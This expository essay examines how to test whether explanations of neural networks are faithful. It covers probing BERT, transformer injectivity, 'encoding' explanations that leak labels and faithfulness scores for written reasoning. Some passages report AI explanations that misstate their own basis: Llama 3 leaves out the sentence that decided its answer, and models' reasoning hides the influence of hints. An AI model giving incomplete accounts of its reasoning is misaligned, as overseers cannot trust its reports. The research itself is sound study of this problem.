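For ordinary networks, the best available test of an explanation is to use it to predict the results of interventions that weren't used to find it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adopts a related standard, that changing a replacement model should have the same effect as changing the original. In the three-bit example, a researcher who has only randomised S and D separately can't choose between "S or D" and "S and D". Setting S to zero would rule out at least one of them, because it should change nothing if the first is correct and half of the outputs if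 the second is correct.

This test still uses the network's own output as the relevance variable, but a good result is informative because the explanation could have failed and nobody had selected it for passing that particular test. Testing only on new prompts gives weaker evidence. In a discussion of the online account of cross-layer transcoders, one reader suggested that faithfulness is about whether an explanation holds up on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could agree on every input while multiplying numbers by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication. Changing a running total halfway through the calculation could tell them apart, but only if the experimenter knows where each model would store it.

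## Whether a reference outside the network avoids the problem

If the problem is that the network supplies its own relevance variable, the obvious remedy is to use one that doesn't depend on the network's weights, such as a linguist's grammar labels or a doctor's diagnosis. People who think the circularity makes the measure uninformative should expect such labels to fix it. But if the problem comes from assuming an observer with unlimited computing power, changing the label should help very little.

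### Probing for grammar

For years, researchers have trained probes to read external labels, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. The word "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". A probe given only the model's vector for "love" can distinguish the two roles only if the vector carries information about the rest of the sentence.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that even if the probe succeeds, mutual information cannot show that the model has learned some grammar, because the value of the mutual information is known in advance. They studied BERT, an early transformer that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, that depends on the word's context. They assume that no two sentences, and no two positions in a sentence, produce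 the same embedding. There are far more possible vectors than sentences, they reason, so an exact match has zero probability if one ignores rounding.

Let X be the sentence, E its embeddings and R any label. BERT computes E from X, so the data-processing inequality gives

I(R;X) ≥ I(R;E)

If the embeddings are unique, someone with a complete list of sentences and embeddings could look up X from E. The inequality therefore also holds in the other direction:

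I(R;E) ≥ I(R;X)

The embeddings must hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and the same is true of any other label. The proof assumes only that the embeddings are unique, so it applies equally to a BERT with random weights. A perfect measurement of this information would therefore fail the weight-independence test, even though a linguist supplied the labels.

### What the probes measured

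Pimentel and colleagues still ran the experiment to see how much a real probe could extract. Like the prediction network in *Learning to Explain*, a probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, contrary to the common advice to keep probes simple.

They compared BERT with a control called fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The gain is the further uncertainty that BERT's embeddings remove:

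gain = H(R|control) − H(R|E)

The labels for English grammatical relations, such as subject and object, had an entropy of 4.48 bits. The probe left 1.00 bits of uncertainty with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. The gain of 0.55 bits is about 12% of the entropy, and it was the largest in the eleven languages tested. The gain depends on the control, though, and it reached 33.7% in Tamil against a weaker control that started with an arbitrary vector for each word.

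For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its contextual embedding identifies the word and so determines the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the worse results to probes that had too little data to learn the mapping.

A perfect estimate of the gain would equal the information that the rest of the sentence provides about the label once the word is known, which is a fact about the language rather than about BERT.

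### Limiting the data instead of the label

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract information. V-information offers one way to define this ease, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) offers another. It describes an observer who starts with some beliefs, learns from a limited number of labelled examples, and then makes predictions. It defines the information in a variable as the amount by which the variable reduces the observer's average surprise.

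This quantity can be negative. Suppose R and Y are independent fair coin flips, but an observer who has seen no data believes that they match with probability 2/3. Without Y, the observer's average surprise about R is 1 bit. With Y, it is

½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 = 1.08

so Y provides −0.08 bits. Something similar happened with real embeddings. When labelled examples were scarce, BERT's vectors made the probe's predictions worse than ignoring the vectors altogether.

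Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that their measure approaches ordinary mutual information as the number of examples grows, provided the observer's beliefs allow for the true distribution. A sentence and its embeddings then become equally informative again. The difference between them comes from the limit on the observer, and the same would be true for an internal label. In line with this, *Before the Choice* (2026) studies a deterministic model's hidden states to learn how the model organises the input's information and whether it uses that information, rather than to find information missing from the input.

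### Are the representations really unique?

Uniqueness was still an assumption in 2020. Nikolaou and colleagues proved it in 2025 for the final hidden states of standard transformer language models, though their theorem doesn't formally cover BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions. Layer 2 of the three-bit network discards A only because its weights are exact. A variant of that network shows why such cases are rare.

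Let S and D both compute (uA − vB)², where u and v are weights. With u = v = 1, this is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they are the same, as in the original network. With u = 1 and v = 0, it is a copy of A, as in the rewired one. In general the four combinations of A and B give the values 0, v², u² and (u − v)². Two of these coincide only if the weights satisfy one of six equations:

- u = 0 or v = 0
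- u = v or u = −v
- u = 2v or v = 2u

Each equation describes a line in the plane of possible weights. Lines have no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of falling on one.

Nikolaou and colleagues' proof has the same structure. A transformer's hidden state is an analytic function of its weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. So for any two prompts, the set of weights that gives both the same final state either includes every setting or has zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a setting that gives the two prompts different final states. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have zero volume. They then show that a step of gradient descent cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights into a set with zero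 volume.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the analysis to each layer separately. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, no two prompts shared a state at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. A few did with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared states in models with 4-bit weights, but activations can still take many values when only the weights are rounded.

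Neither formal proof covers networks with ReLU units, and a single unit shows the difficulty. ReLU(A − B − 0.5) merges three of the four combinations of A and B by outputting zero for each, and it still does so if the weights change slightly.

The theorem weakens the case for external labels. Earlier, using A as the relevance variable distinguished the original network from the rewired one, while using the output did not. The table shows that this advantage of A is fragile.

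| Weights | S when (A, B) is (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Information about A in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 1 (original) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 bits |
| u = 1, v = 0.999 | 0, 0.998, 1, 0.000001 | 1 bit |
| u = 1, v = 0 (rewired) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 bit |

The network in the middle row behaves almost exactly like the original, but its score matches the rewired network's. An external label can therefore reveal a loss of information at a hidden layer only if the layer merges different inputs, and the hidden layers of a typical language model do not. An observer who can only check whether S is above 0.5 would still find no information about A in the first two rows.

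A successful probe may also not have detected the property that its labels describe. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe may predict the category just by identifying the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the model may not use what the probe finds, as with D in the three-bit network. Taking the labels from outside the network doesn't solve either problem.

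### When the choice of features gives away the label

Limiting an explanation to part of the input is the usual way to avoid saturation, whichever reference a researcher uses. But a method can still reveal the answer through its choice of which part to show. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes a hypothetical method that should show which details of a patient's record point to bacterial pneumonia rather than a cold. Instead, it displays the patient's height if the whole record makes pneumonia likely, and hair colour otherwise. Neither detail is relevant, but anyone who knows the method can diagnose patients from the display as accurately as from the full record.

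The relevance variable here is the patient's actual diagnosis, which comes from outside the network. Information about the diagnosis enters the explanation through the choice of what to display.

Puli and colleagues make this precise. Let v be a set of features, x_v the values of those features, and E_v an indicator that is 1 if the method selects exactly v. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

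P(R | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(R | x_v)

Knowing that the method chose these features changes the prediction, even for someone who already knows their values. Suppose half of all patients of a certain height have pneumonia, and the method displays height mostly for those who do. The height alone leaves the probability at 50%, but knowing that the method displayed it makes pneumonia likely.

A less contrived case is a prediction problem, unrelated to the three-bit network, whose inputs are three fair bits: x₁, x₂ and a control bit, c. If c = 1, the label equals x₁ with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, it equals x₂ with probability 0.9. A method that displays x₁ when c = 1 and x₂ when c = 0 always picks the bit that matters, but it does not display c, which determines the choice. If x₁ is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is only 0.7, because x₁ matters only half of the time. Someone who also knows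 that the method chose x₁ can infer that c = 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

### One pixel per digit

Encoding can arise unintentionally. The method from *Learning to Explain* trains its explainer together with a second network that predicts the label from the selection. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) applied this method to handwritten digits from MNIST and let the explainer select one pixel per image. From that pixel, the second network identified the digit correctly in 96.0% of 10,000 test images.

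No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. Puli and colleagues note that the selected pixel can be a black one from the background and still predict the digit with over 90% accuracy. The explainer had identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the second network had learned to read this code. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixel positions, and the code needs only ten, one for each digit. Jethani and colleagues rescored the same selections with a network trained on random sets of pixels, so it could not have learned the code. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about as good as guessing.

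They also prove that this strategy is optimal under common conditions. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, joint training with a penalty on the number of features favours selecting at most one feature per input. A deterministic network's top answer is always determined by its input, which meets the first condition, so an internal reference can have the same problem.

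### Scores that detect encoding

Puli and colleagues tested whether existing scores for explanations would detect encoding. ROAR and FRESH remove the selected features and measure how well the remaining ones predict the label, with worse prediction giving a better score. In the control-bit example, removing x₁ when c = 1 leaves bits that provide no information about the label, so the encoding explanation gets the highest possible rating on both scores.

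EVAL-X, the score that Jethani and colleagues used for the pixels, is the average log-probability of the label given only the displayed values. STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information between E_v and R, given x_v)

The table shows both scores in bits for the control-bit example, calculated from their definitions with α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used in their experiments.

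| What the explanation displays | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of x₁ and x₂ matters | No | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| Only whichever of x₁ and x₂ matters | Yes | −0.64 | −3.57 |
| Always x₁ | No | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Always c | No | −1.00 | −1.00 |

EVAL-X partly avoids the problem. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, as the top row illustrates. But if an explanation may show only one bit, the encoding explanation scores highest. STRIPE-X ranks it last, and they prove that with a large enough α, STRIPE-X always ranks encoding explanations below the others. In practice, trained networks have to estimate both terms of STRIPE-X, and a bad estimate of the penalty can give a good explanation a low score.

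Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations written by a language model, Llama 3. They gave it reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to identify the reviewer's opinion of the film and list every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied.

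A method can also rule out encoding in advance. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, prove that a selection leaks no information exactly when the probability of making it depends only on the values of the selected features. Their method meets this condition by revealing features in rounds, choosing each new feature based on those already revealed. In the control-bit example, it would have to reveal c before it could choose correctly between x₁ and x₂.

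They also show that a selection can reveal hidden features as well as the label. Suppose the label is the sum of two bits. A method displays the first bit if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. A reader who knows this rule can always recover both bits and their sum, although the method hides 62.5% of the values.

### Could features inside a network encode too?

Puli and colleagues define encoding for parts of the input. They allow the label to come from real data or from a model's own answers, so the definition covers both external and internal references. Applying this definition to features inside a network is an inference from their work, but the formula doesn't depend on where the features come from.

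In the three-bit network, for example, a method could display A when the output is 1 and B when the output is 0. Neither bit alone carries any information about the output, but the choice between them reveals it. A circuit that stays the same for every input cannot reveal the output this way. The risk arises with methods that select different features for each input, especially if they train a separate network to predict the output from the selection.

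### A second model as the reference

Another way to get outside the network is to ask a different network. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, do this for the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. They want to know whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached the answer, and they distinguish three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
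- Completeness: given the reasoning, the prompt provides little further information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

To measure sufficiency, they give the reasoning to a separate reference model and calculate its uncertainty about the answer. They write that this choice "avoids circularity". The worry about circularity is reasonable, since the model that wrote the reasoning might be able to predict its own answer for reasons that no other reader could find in the text.

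They tested their scores on difficult science questions with added hints, keeping only the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so a good score should rank Qwen3-8B higher.

| Score | Model it uses | Ranks Qwen3-8B higher? |
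|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the answer, given the reasoning | Reference model | Yes |
| Share of the answer's sensitivity that comes from the prompt | Model under study | Yes |
| Share of the answer's sensitivity that comes from the reasoning | Model under study | Yes |
| KL divergence when the answer can no longer draw on the reasoning | Model under study | No |

The two sensitivity scores use gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. Both are computed entirely from the model under study and still rank the models correctly. The KL score reverses the order, and Jia and colleagues consider it unreliable on its own. The outside model therefore can't fully explain the successful ranking. Jia and colleagues did not report the uncertainty score with the model under study in place of the reference model, which would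 have isolated the reference model's effect. With only two models to rank, a score also has an even chance of being right by luck.

Jia and colleagues also calculated a version of the KL score with the reference model, but they warn that this version measures whether the reference model relies on the reasoning, not whether the model under study does. If the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the score will be low even if the model under study needed every step. An outside model is a sensible way to test whether the text contains enough information to predict the answer, but evidence that a particular network used the text has to come from that network's behaviour.

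### A check that can fail

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and that training must not have been able to adapt the explanation to the check. It suggests that this is a better criterion than whether the reference is external.

The paper applies this to a method in which one network describes an activation in English and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the first network when the second succeeds. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. If someone replaced the second with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only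 if the new wording changed the reconstruction. The score depends on how well a description identifies an activation, so it can't refute a false account of what the activation does.

The paper contrasts this with an experiment on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and researchers suspected that it had first identified the state as Texas. They replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer could have stayed the same or changed to something unrelated. The reference in this experiment was the model's own output, so an internal reference can support an independent check.

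A reference outside the network can still fail to show what matters inside it. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. His answers usually matched the correct ones, which are a fully external reference. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions to which they didn't know the answers, Hans failed, because he had been responding to subtle changes in the questioner's posture. Similarly, an image classifier identified photographs of horses almost perfectly because many of them carried a copyright tag.

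### Circular data and circular definitions

A familiar kind of circularity in research comes from using the same data to select something and then to test it. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 neurons that switch on and off at random, and looks for the one that best matches a yes-or-no label on 20 inputs. There is a 72% chance that at least one neuron will match 17 or more of the labels, so the best neuron's accuracy on those inputs will probably be 85% or higher, even though no neuron has any connection with the label. The researcher can avoid this error by testing the chosen neuron on new inputs, where it will match about half of the labels.

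Testing on new inputs removes errors caused by a chance match in the original sample, but it doesn't help when the definition of the score guarantees the result. A full layer determines the network's output on every input, so it will score the maximum on new data too.

The single pixel in MNIST shows that this distinction also matters for external labels. The 96.0% accuracy came from test images that neither network had seen in training. The accuracy held up because the explainer had learned a general rule for encoding each digit as a pixel position, and the second network had learned to decode it. More test images would have confirmed the result. Jethani and colleagues exposed the problem on the same images by scoring the selections differently.
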